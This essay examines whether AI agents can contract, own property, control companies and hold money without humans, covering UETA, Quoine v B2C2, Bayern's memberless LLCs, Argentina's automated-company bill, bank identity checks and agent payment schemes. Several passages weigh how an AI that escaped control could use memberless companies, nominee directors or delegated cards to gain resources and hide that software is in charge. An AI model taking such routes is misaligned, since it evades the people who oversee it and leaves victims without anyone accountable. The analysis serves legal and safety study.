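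A signature is supposed to show that somebody meant to be bound, so the drafters had to explain where that intention comes from when a program acts alone. They wrote that it "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They reasoned that a program has no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could adapt the definition if that happened.

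Congress passed a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That person can be a company. But if an AI had escaped its developer's control and was buying electricity for itself, there might be no person to bind. The supplier would then have nobody to sue for an unpaid bill, though this might not matter if the AI paid in advance.

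The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that a separate Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries adopt this and other recent UN texts. Under the UN text, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree in advance who is legally treated as having produced the software's output. If they haven't, the output counts as the action of the person who uses the system to produce it. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists factors that may help a court identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

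The drafters took some care not to present the software as a party to the contract. They wrote "action" instead of "decision" because "decision" might imply that the system had an independent will. The guide also calls automated systems tools without legal personality.

If Swedish law takes the same approach, the electricity contract that Mona reportedly signed binds the company behind Andon Café just as if an employee had signed it, so the supplier did not need a human signature.

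The UN guide says that a contract may still require human involvement in some action, and that other laws may restrict or forbid automated systems. An electricity supplier could, for example, write into a data centre's contract that a named manager must approve every change to it.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The best-known test of these ideas is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case in which trades between computer programs went badly wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program, which placed most of the orders that kept the market active. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so the program could no longer read prices on other exchanges.

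With few normal orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available, about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed 10 bitcoin as a fallback price so that his software would keep running if the order book was empty. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

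Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had traded under a mistake about the price. The judges first found that contracts existed, even though nobody on either side had known that the trades would happen. In 2007, an English court had similarly held that insurers were bound by policies that software issued on their behalf, even if the insurers were temporarily unaware of them.

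The argument about mistake was harder. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a basic term can make a contract void if the other side actually knew of it. A court can also intervene if the other side merely ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. B2C2's software had no knowledge in the relevant sense, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They concluded he was not, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

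The four judges in the majority included Singapore's chief justice and a former chief justice of Australia, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and a trader who saw that price would surely have suspected an error.

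The majority's approach suits B2C2's program because the program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so its programmer could in principle have worked out what it would do. A language model that negotiates by email may agree to terms its developer never considered, so asking what the developer knew may do little to resolve a dispute over them.

The UN Model Law covers systems of both kinds. Under it, one party cannot rely on an action by the other party's software if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known that. This rule doesn't single out the programmer's knowledge, so it might have helped Quoine's customers. It would be less help to a company whose AI placed an unwanted order that looked normal. Surprise alone doesn't stop an action from counting as the company's own. A misaligned AI with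 authority to buy things could therefore commit its company to contracts that nobody there wanted, and a supplier with no reason to be suspicious could enforce them.

### Why the AI doesn't own what it buys

If an AI agent buys a server for a company, the company owns the server. Ownership requires legal personality, which most legal systems give only to humans and to artificial persons such as companies. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, sees little doubt that a state could give AI systems some form of legal personality. New Zealand has given it to a river, and Indian law recognises temples as persons.

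Chesterman argues in a later chapter, *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), that states should not grant AI systems legal personality for now. The systems don't need it to take part in commerce, because the rules on electronic agents already let them do so. Granting it could also let people escape responsibility. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. A legislature could require the car to hold money or insurance, but compulsory insurance for the manufacturer would do the same job without creating a new legal person.

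Chesterman also mentions a comparison with the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage and trade with but the master legally owned. Luna's budget at Andon Market worked in much the same way, since Luna chose the stock and Andon Labs owned it. An AI could run a very large business on these terms without owning any of it, for as long as the owner allowed.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, as well as for bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things. According to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a bill in Ohio would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business.

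The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states where legislators have introduced or passed such laws. Its author, Tony Rost, objects that they close the question permanently because none expires or provides for a scientific review. That is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal any of them, but an expiry date would at least force a vote. The laws also don't change the usual arrangement, so a company can still own a data centre in Utah and let an AI decide everything that happens inside it.

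### Witnesses and notaries

Legislatures have been slower to remove humans from transfers of land and from certain other documents, such as wills.

In England and Wales, a transfer of land generally needs a deed. An individual who makes a deed must sign it in front of a witness, who then signs too. The witness is there so that someone can later confirm that this person signed, and doesn't have to read the deed or judge whether the deal is sensible. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in *Electronic Execution of Documents* (2019) that the signature could be electronic but that the witness had to be physically present.

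German law requires much more. A contract to sell land is generally void unless a notary records it, and a German notary is a trained lawyer who holds a public office. The notary checks who the parties are, finds out what they want, explains the legal consequences and reads the document aloud before they sign. The notary therefore vouches for the parties' understanding as well as their identity. The notary must also refuse to act if the deal has a plainly dishonest purpose, and can block the sale by doing so.

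The American statutes that let software make contracts unsupervised still require a human for notarisation. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act give the example of a buyer who wants to email a notarised agreement to purchase a house. The notary must be in the room with the buyer, be satisfied about the buyer's identity and attach an electronic signature, but is not expected to advise on the price. Many states have since allowed notaries to appear by video, a change that emergency rules during the Covid-19 pandemic sped up, but the notary is still a person. The U.S. Code likewise accepts an electronic notarisation only with the signature of "the person authorized to perform those acts".

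The American drafters considered leaving land out of their Act but found no good reason to, because a deed can be effective between buyer and seller before anyone files it with a public office. Filing protects the buyer against third parties, such as someone who later buys the same land from the same seller. But the offices that record deeds generally require a notary's certificate first, so a buyer who wants that protection still needs a notary.

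Could software do what these people do? In *Consideration and Form* (1941), the legal scholar Lon Fuller argued that formalities provide evidence of a deal and make people stop and think before they commit themselves. Software could probably supply the evidence, for instance with a video of the signing and a digital signature, which is a mathematical proof that the holder of a secret key approved a document. But digital signatures rely on cryptography. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms.

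Notarization is meant to make people stop and think, which is harder to achieve when an AI has negotiated the purchase. German law lets the parties to a land sale send representatives, so a company could give one employee a power of attorney to see the notary about every site its AI selects. The notary would then be explaining the sale to someone who may have had no part in choosing the land. She could still refuse to sign, but the company could appoint someone else. The notary would be harder to bypass, because all German notaries have the same duties.

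### What registered title is good for

The developer of a power station or data centre has to buy or lease land, just as Andon Labs leased its shop in San Francisco. In England, a buyer becomes the legal owner through registration, and the register normally settles who owns the land, although a court can order a mistake to be corrected. German law similarly protects a buyer who relied in good faith on the land register. Most American counties keep deeds on file but don't guarantee that they are valid, so buyers commonly take out title insurance.

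An owner with good title can ask a court to remove an occupier, sell the land to a stranger who has never seen it, or offer it to a bank as security for a loan. But if an occupier refuses to leave, the owner still needs officials who are willing and able to remove them.

Controlling property can sometimes lead to legal ownership. In England, a person who has occupied registered land for ten years without permission can apply to become its owner. In most cases the registered owner can object and then has two years to recover the land. An AI that had run a site for ten years could not apply, because it is not a legal person.

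Many people live and work on land without registered title to it. The World Bank estimated in *Why Secure Land Rights Matter* (2017) that only 30% of the world's population had such a title. In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), Hernando de Soto, whom Searle cites on people without deeds, put the share of city dwellers in housing without proper legal title at 53% in Peru and 92% in Egypt. He valued such property across developing and former communist countries at $9.3 trillion. That figure is rough, and the economist Christopher Woodruff argued in a review of the book that it was considerably too high. Even so, whole cities clearly function without the paperwork. People build houses, rent out rooms and sell to neighbours who know whose house it is.

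De Soto thought the main harm of lacking title was that owners couldn't borrow against their houses. The economists Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky tested this in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). In 1981, squatters had settled in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires on land that turned out to have several private owners. The government later offered to buy the land and give it to the squatters. Some of the owners accepted and others fought the offer in court, so some families got title while similar families nearby did not. The families with title invested more in their houses and their children got more schooling, but their access to credit improved only slightly, apparently because banks wanted borrowers to have a steady income as well as a deed.

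Lacking title would probably be a bigger problem for an AI that controlled a data centre than it was for the families in Buenos Aires. A family can build a house room by room from its wages, but a large data centre costs billions of dollars, often borrowed, and lenders of such sums want security that a court will enforce. The families also had neighbours who accepted them and a government that was trying to give them the land. An AI that held on to somebody else's building could expect the registered owner to go to court, and perhaps to ask the utility to cut off the power.

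## Can a company exist with no human in it?

An AI cannot own a data centre, but a company can. If an AI controlled a company with no human owners or managers, it would have most of what ownership offers, such as the right to ask a court to remove a trespasser, even if no legislature recognised the AI as a person.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company to exist with no human in it. He relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of company whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts.

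### Bayern's company with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps. A founder registers an LLC with herself as the only member. She has it adopt an operating agreement (the private contract that governs an LLC) that commits the company to whatever a piece of software decides. She transfers the software and its computers to the company. Then she resigns, leaving the company with no members. The operating agreement still gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software doesn't need to be intelligent. A simple program that resells cloud storage would do, as long as a court could verify its decisions.

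This works only if the law allows four things. First, an LLC must be able to own property and make contracts, which nobody disputes. Second, its operating agreement must be able to hand decisions to software. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", under which an agreement can adopt the output of a physical system as the act of the company. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make her agreement as precise as necessary.

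The company must also survive the departure of its last member. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Finally, other states must accept the result. They generally do, because American courts judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state that registered it, so one permissive state would be enough.

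The weakest of these premises is that the company can survive without members. New York's statute allows an LLC 180 days without members, or any "other period" that the operating agreement provides. This seems intended to give the LLC time to find a new member. An agreement that set the period at a thousand years would fit the statute's wording, but probably not the legislature's intent.

### Would a court accept it?

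Matthew Scherer, a lawyer and Bayern's main critic, first argues that a New York company without members is no longer an LLC, because the state defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern points out that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly lets an LLC continue for 180 days with no members. The definition therefore cannot determine how long an LLC may go without members.

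Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run an LLC. Bayern answers that the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so every LLC fits one of the two descriptions whether or not it has members. Scherer also treats the phrase "him or her" in New York's description of a manager as a sign that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control, but companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

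Several states let people register an LLC before it has any members. Lawyers keep these "shelf" companies until a client needs one, and Virginia sets no default limit on how long they can go without members. Bayern concedes that a memberless shelf company differs from one that trades under the control of software. Still, the practice makes it hard to argue that legislators never imagined a company without members.

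Dissolution would not end the company immediately either. A dissolved LLC can still bring lawsuits and sell property while it winds up its affairs, which can take years. Bayern thinks software could control that process too. Scherer had quoted a 1934 New York ruling that dissolution means a corporation's "utter extinction", but New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year.

Scherer's broader objection is that judges would find a company without people absurd and would look for a way to stop it. Bayern asks how the case would reach them. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that software controls the owner. It is unclear what harm the neighbours could complain of, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company. He adds that lawyers once considered single-member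 companies a dubious loophole, but such companies are now common.

Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about the statutory text. His prediction about judges is weaker because the robot in his example has hurt nobody. If a memberless LLC had defrauded thousands of people, a judge would have a strong reason to read the statute narrowly, and Bayern says he would not defend a literal reading that led to bad results. His technique leaves the company open to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. If someone sued the company, it would need to hire a lawyer or it could lose by default. Bayern suggests keeping one on retainer from the start, with authority only to respond to lawsuits.

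### Members who cannot interfere

Bayern also describes ways to get nearly the same result without an empty company. A founder can set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human member. Delaware corporate law stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically contain no such rule.

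Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines a founder who pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join an LLC whose operating agreement lets software run the business. Any new decision or change to the agreement needs the consent of 990 members. The founder also pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so no proposal can pass.

The members' veto here protects the software, because the software already runs the business and keeps running it if they refuse consent. A rule that requires human consent therefore gives people control only if nothing happens without that consent.

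A dishonest founder would not need any of this. Operating agreements are usually private, so she could file a false name as the member. Bayern concludes that the law probably could not keep algorithms out of basic legal relationships even if legislators wanted it to. That goes too far, since a supplier or a bank can demand more evidence than a company registry does. But if a registry never checks names, its records do not show whether a company has a human in it.

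Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that algorithms could lawfully control companies, but the prospect horrified him. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he wrote, in a line that Bayern quotes, that the "survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of the argument. LoPucki expected such companies to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies with human managers. The company would give the software an identity, so the software could trade and accumulate wealth without anyone realising that it was software.

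LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, a gap that beneficial ownership rules are supposed to close. States and countries also compete for registrations, and a company can move if one of them tightens its rules. The warning seemed remote in 2018, when software could not run much of a business. It is less remote now that AI agents have hired staff and obtained a permit in Stockholm. But human criminals can already hide behind ordinary shell companies, so a company without members would make the most difference to an AI that had no human accomplice.

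### Laws that demand a human director

Some kinds of company must have a human in them. Delaware, the legal home of many of America's largest companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The rule doesn't apply to Delaware LLCs, which can have another company as their manager. A founder who doesn't want a human board can therefore form a Delaware LLC instead.

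Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Its other directors can be companies. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one, and ignoring the order is an offence. The company still exists and owns its property, however, because in Hart's terms the section imposes a duty rather than a condition of validity.

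Other sections of the Act also require the British director to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. A director who approved everything an AI proposed without reading it would probably breach those duties. Her appointment would still satisfy section 155, which requires only that the company have a human director.

German legal scholars have argued about companies without members for more than a century. In 1915, the jurist Max Hachenburg published an article on the *Keinmann-GmbH*, a limited company with nobody in it. Bayern and colleagues explain that one can arise by accident, for instance when a company inherits its own shares from its only member. Hachenburg thought the empty company could last indefinitely, but most German scholars think it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their reasons is that it has no working body to make decisions.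 Bayern and colleagues reply that this objection is much weaker if software can make those decisions.

German law separately requires the managing director of such a company to be a natural person. Bayern's technique removes only the owners, so a German company that used it would still need a human to act for it.

### Companies governed by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, to hold money and carry out its members' decisions. Members usually hold digital tokens that let them vote. Some DAOs put many decisions to a vote, while others leave most to the code.

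DAOs that never registered as companies have exposed their members to lawsuits. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that Lido DAO, a cryptocurrency service with no formal owners, was a general partnership. Partners in a general partnership are personally liable for its debts, and the judge thought some investment firms holding Lido's tokens could plausibly be partners.

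American states have offered these groups a safer legal form. Since 2018, Vermont has allowed a type of LLC to govern itself wholly or partly through a blockchain. Wyoming's statute, which took effect in 2021, lets a DAO register as an LLC and lets its founders choose to have an algorithm manage it. The members then get the usual protection from the company's debts.

The Wyoming statute still requires a DAO to have at least one member and a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers, but either can be a company. As passed in 2021, the statute also required that someone be able to update the code of an algorithmically managed DAO, and it dissolved any DAO that had taken no action for a year. These provisions make it harder for a program to keep running indefinitely after everyone has lost interest in it, but they don't require a human to approve its day-to-day actions.

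A Wyoming DAO could therefore depend less on human decisions than a British company does, though more on members than Bayern's LLC. In 2024 Wyoming added another legal form, for non-profit DAOs, which requires at least 100 members. Faking 100 members is harder than faking one, but the number of members is weak evidence of who has control, as Bayern's example of a thousand strangers shows.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

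Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promised something much closer to a company with no humans. El Cronista explains that existing Argentine law makes no provision for a company without persons, meaning humans or other companies with human representatives. On 29 May 2026 Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law.

Milei described the plan in the Financial Times on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run and that could have human shareholders but would not need them. He also argued that AI systems that exercise their own judgement in unpredictable environments could not exist without limited liability.

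The bill itself is more cautious. It would let a company operate through algorithms or AI agents with no employees, as long as its name includes the word "Automated", according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. A company with no employees can still have shareholders and directors. María Eugenia Lafuente, general counsel of the advisory firm BDO in Argentina, told the Buenos Aires Herald that the law would be the first of its kind in the world. The attorney Pablo Serdán told the paper that the nearest existing equivalent was AI agents that make contracts and move funds on their own, but these "always exist within a company".

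The bill also creates a Decentralised Autonomous Operational Company, a type of company modelled on the DAO. Its ownership takes the form of digital tokens, and its operations can run autonomously on a blockchain. It nevertheless needs people in several roles:

| Role | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Administrators | Humans, whose appointment and departure go on the public register |
| Promoter | The person who signs the founding document and organises the company's formation |
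| Compliance officer | One of the company's representatives, if it must register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering authority |
| Token holders | Holders whose identity the company has checked |

The company must keep records that let someone reconstruct its finances at any earlier date. It dissolves if its main program can never run again, or if a change to the program removes the checks on token holders' identity. Creating this type of company does not give the AI legal personality.

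The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), drawing on legal analyses of the draft, describes the human representative, the compliance officer and a promoter who "answers without limit" for the company's obligations at formation. Here "without limit" means that a creditor can pursue the promoter for the whole of a debt from the formation period. The promoter's liability to outsiders for those obligations ends once the company is properly registered. After that, the company pays its debts, and for any damage its program causes, from its own assets. An administrator is liable for personal wrongdoing, such as fraud or abuse of powers, but does not guarantee the company's debts.

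The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari reminded him that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

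Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would know which entity to pursue. He has a point, since a registered company has a name and can be sued, unlike a program of unknown origin. But that is little help to an injured person if the company has no money and nobody else is liable. The Next Web adds that the threat of prosecution restrains human executives but has little effect on an algorithm.

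The bill then stalled in the Senate until a committee resumed debating it on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). At a meeting on 19 August, Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-chair, objected that nobody would have to answer for it if one of these companies caused harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026).

The government backed down the same day. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that companies using AI would have to include a responsible person. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, told the committee that her side wanted much firmer responsibility for automated companies, with "responsables físicos" (responsible human beings).

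The details were less firm than that phrase. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the new wording would require a responsible natural or legal person, and Bullrich explained that the administrative body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. Because a company is a legal person, a final text that followed her explanation could let one company take responsibility for another, with a human involved only through the responsible company. The change would still matter for "Automated" companies, whereas the DAO chapter already required human administrators.

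On 20 August the bill was still in committee, with further hearings to come, and its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, also covers automated companies and DAOs. It is called the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, or "Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility".

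### Bans on AI personality, and the A-corp

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, but their laws would not clearly stop Bayern's founder. In Utah, for example, public bodies may not recognise an AI as a person. An official who registered an LLC controlled by an AI would be recognising only the LLC as a person.

Ohio's bill comes closer to addressing the problem because it would also bar AI systems from leadership positions in a business. A court could well decide that software holds such a position if an operating agreement names it as the source of every decision. Even then, a human manager could take the title and follow the software's advice. A legislature that wanted to rule out companies without people would do better to require every LLC to have a human member or director, which none of these personhood bans explicitly does.

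*How to Count AIs* proposes making AI agents carry credentials from a registered entity called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. As a compromise, AI systems would run the A-corp but humans would own it. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Someone injured by an agent could sue the A-corp without first working out which of many identical copies of a model had acted.

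The A-corp also gives the AIs that run it a reason to be careful about which other AIs they let in, because a reckless one could lose assets they all need. This reason applies only if the AIs want to keep the assets for later use. An AI that planned to spend everything on one harmful act would have no reason to be careful, and the human owners might not learn what it had done until they received the lawsuit.

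### Why the last human is usually there to be liable

Not all of these arrangements need a human to stay involved. Bayern's LLC needs a founder to set it up, but no human remains in it after she resigns.

| Arrangement | Humans it needs | What they are answerable for |
|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | A founder, who then leaves | Normally nothing after leaving |
| Delaware corporation | Directors | Their own breaches of duty |
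| British company | At least one director | Their own breaches of duty, and some offences by the company |
| Wyoming DAO | Possibly none directly, since a company can be a member | Normally only what members have invested |
| Argentina's DAO, as first drafted | A promoter and administrators, and sometimes a compliance officer | Debts from formation until registration, then their own misconduct |
| A-corp | Owners | What they have invested |

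When legislators require a company to have a human, they mostly want someone to be accountable, and most of the rules allow software to make the company's ordinary decisions. But a court cannot imprison software, and taking the company's money may not be enough. If a company with $1 million causes $50 million of damage, its victims can recover at most $1 million from it. A human director who could go to prison or lose her own savings has a reason to prevent the damage.

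A person who is liable for a company rarely has to pay its debts. Limited liability protects shareholders from those debts, and directors usually pay only for their own wrongdoing. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims more reliably than a director of modest means. It would replace only part of what the human provides, though, because it does not supply a person who can be imprisoned if the company breaks the law.

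Being answerable for a company also takes much less time than managing it. Neither Delaware nor Britain sets a general limit on how many companies one person can direct. If AI systems ran 10,000 companies that each needed a human director, one person could in principle be the director of all of them.

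## Can an AI hold and spend money without a human account holder?

A company that software controls normally needs a bank account to pay bills such as electricity, and a bank will not open one until it has identified at least one human. Software can then make payments from the account with very little human involvement. An AI can also hold crypto-assets (digital tokens such as bitcoin) without any account.

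### Opening the account

Banks check identities because criminals would otherwise move money under false names. A person opening an account usually gives her name, date of birth and address, which the bank verifies against an official document or a database. For a company, the bank confirms that it exists and then identifies the people behind it, including the beneficial owner.

The usual definition of a beneficial owner comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose anti-money-laundering standards most countries write into their own law. Knobel's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* explains that someone can qualify through a controlling stake or control by other means. A second company cannot be the beneficial owner, so the bank has to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches a human. According to NameScan's *What is a Beneficial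 Owner?*, a bank that cannot identify such a person can record the senior managing official instead.

FATF tightened its standard on company ownership in 2022. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains that authorities must have access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who really owns companies. According to the FSRC, the financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis, the information must also show how those people exercise ownership or control, which is hard if software makes the decisions.

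A bank that followed these rules would probably turn away Bayern's LLC with no members, because it has no owner, no human in control and no manager to record as a fallback. The bank could more easily accept a British company controlled by software, because it could record the company's human director as the senior managing official even if she had never made a decision for the company. The bank's file would then be complete without showing that software was in charge.

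Knobel, who researches beneficial ownership for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, distinguishes such a company from older puzzles about who is in control. Two companies that own each other seem to have no human owner, but investigators can still identify the person who manages their bank accounts and signs their contracts as the one in control. If a simple program buys gold below one price and sells it above another, the person who chose the prices is in control. But if an AI makes decisions that even its developers cannot predict, a founder who merely paid for the service has no real influence over the company. The law could still name her as beneficial owner because she owns the shares. That would not work if someone had asked an AI to make money and the AI had set up companies in which that person held no shares.

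Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially, as an owner. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. This definition would cover a founder who collected the profits, but not a misaligned AI that spent all its revenue on more chips and paid nobody a dividend. Against such an AI, a bank's refusal to open the account is more useful than a better definition, because the bank can refuse without working out who the owner is. American banks still have to identify the owners of their corporate customers, even though in 2025 the government stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to it.

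*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the models of the time, since superseded, struggled with several steps, including identity checks.

### From the card to the merchant's bank

Suppose a company's AI agent uses the company's card to buy a replacement part for a server. The merchant's system sends the card details through a network such as Visa to the company's bank. The bank's software checks for available funds and signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds. The banks typically settle with each other within a few days. Nobody at the company or the banks has to do anything for an ordinary payment to go through.

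The main exception is authentication, the check that the account holder is the one paying. In Britain and the EU, the rules on strong customer authentication generally require two independent proofs for an online payment, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Suresh, who leads work on agent payments at the payment processor Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that these rules can prevent an agent from completing a purchase.

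Agents also fit poorly into the card networks' categories. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a briefing by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the networks distinguish purchases a cardholder makes in the moment from charges she authorized earlier and a merchant makes later, such as a monthly subscription. An agent told to wait for a low price may buy weeks after its user last checked on it, from a merchant she has never dealt with. If her bank sends a code to her phone, the purchase may time out before she enters it.

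| Stage | Does it need a human? |
|---|---|
| Opening the account | Yes, the customer or the people behind a corporate customer |
| Giving an agent access to it | Yes, normally once |
| Approving a purchase | Sometimes for every purchase, sometimes once in advance |
| The bank's decision to pay | Not usually |
| Settlement between the banks | No |
| Disputing the payment | Yes, somebody has to complain |

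HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* asks whether British rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT consults on modernising payment services regulation* (2026) reports that the Treasury had already committed to start revoking the statutory authentication rules so that the financial regulator could write more flexible ones. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that even under the existing rules, a user might be able to authenticate once, when she sets up the agent, but cautions that this would have to satisfy the rules in substance as well as form.

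### Shopping with somebody else's card

Most AI agents that spend money today use a person's or company's account. Luna, for example, paid for Andon Market's stock with Andon Labs' corporate card. Payment companies have been adapting their systems to this arrangement for the past two years.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company launched for some American subscribers on 13 November 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. A user adds her card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date,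 so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number.

OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to AI agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa, which announced in June that it had connected its network to ChatGPT, expects the same. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, suggested that an agent would at first ask before each purchase, but after a thousand approvals might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*).

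If a user agreed to let an AI system make purchases for her, she would still be the account holder but would no longer approve each purchase, and this would require no change in the law. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls this kind of authorisation "prospective and conditional", because the user sets the conditions in advance and may learn of a purchase only afterwards.

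The payment industry's new schemes are meant to make up for the user's absence with better records. Google and Visa launched the first two schemes below in 2025.

| Scheme | How it connects a payment to a human |
|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Digital signatures tie the purchase to the user's instructions and to the contents of the cart |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The merchant can verify that the network has approved the agent and which customer it is acting for |
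| Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The agent gets a token that works only for one merchant and one total |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A cryptographic record proves what the user authorised |

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* presents that record as something consumers, retailers and banks can all rely on. The record can prove that a user authorised an agent to spend up to $500 on a laptop, but not that she would have wanted the laptop the agent chose. None of these schemes gives the agent its own account. Each assumes a customer whose bank has already checked her identity.

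An agent with delegated money could also pay for the computing time it needs to keep running. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy additional inference (computing time to run AI models) within limits the user sets. Such an agent could keep paying only until it reached the user's limit or the user cancelled the card.

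There are few public figures on how much AI agents buy. TrendFlows' *When Your AI Agent Picks Up the Tab*, a weak source because the website is anonymous, reports hundreds of purchases in a closed Visa trial by December 2025. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live AI agent payment within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Visa (2026) announced live purchases at participating European merchants in July. These numbers are tiny for networks that handle hundreds of millions of payments a day, though they may have grown a great deal since. There is also some demand. Suresh cites a Worldpay survey in which 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, though 95% had at least one concern.

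### Who pays for the agent's mistakes?

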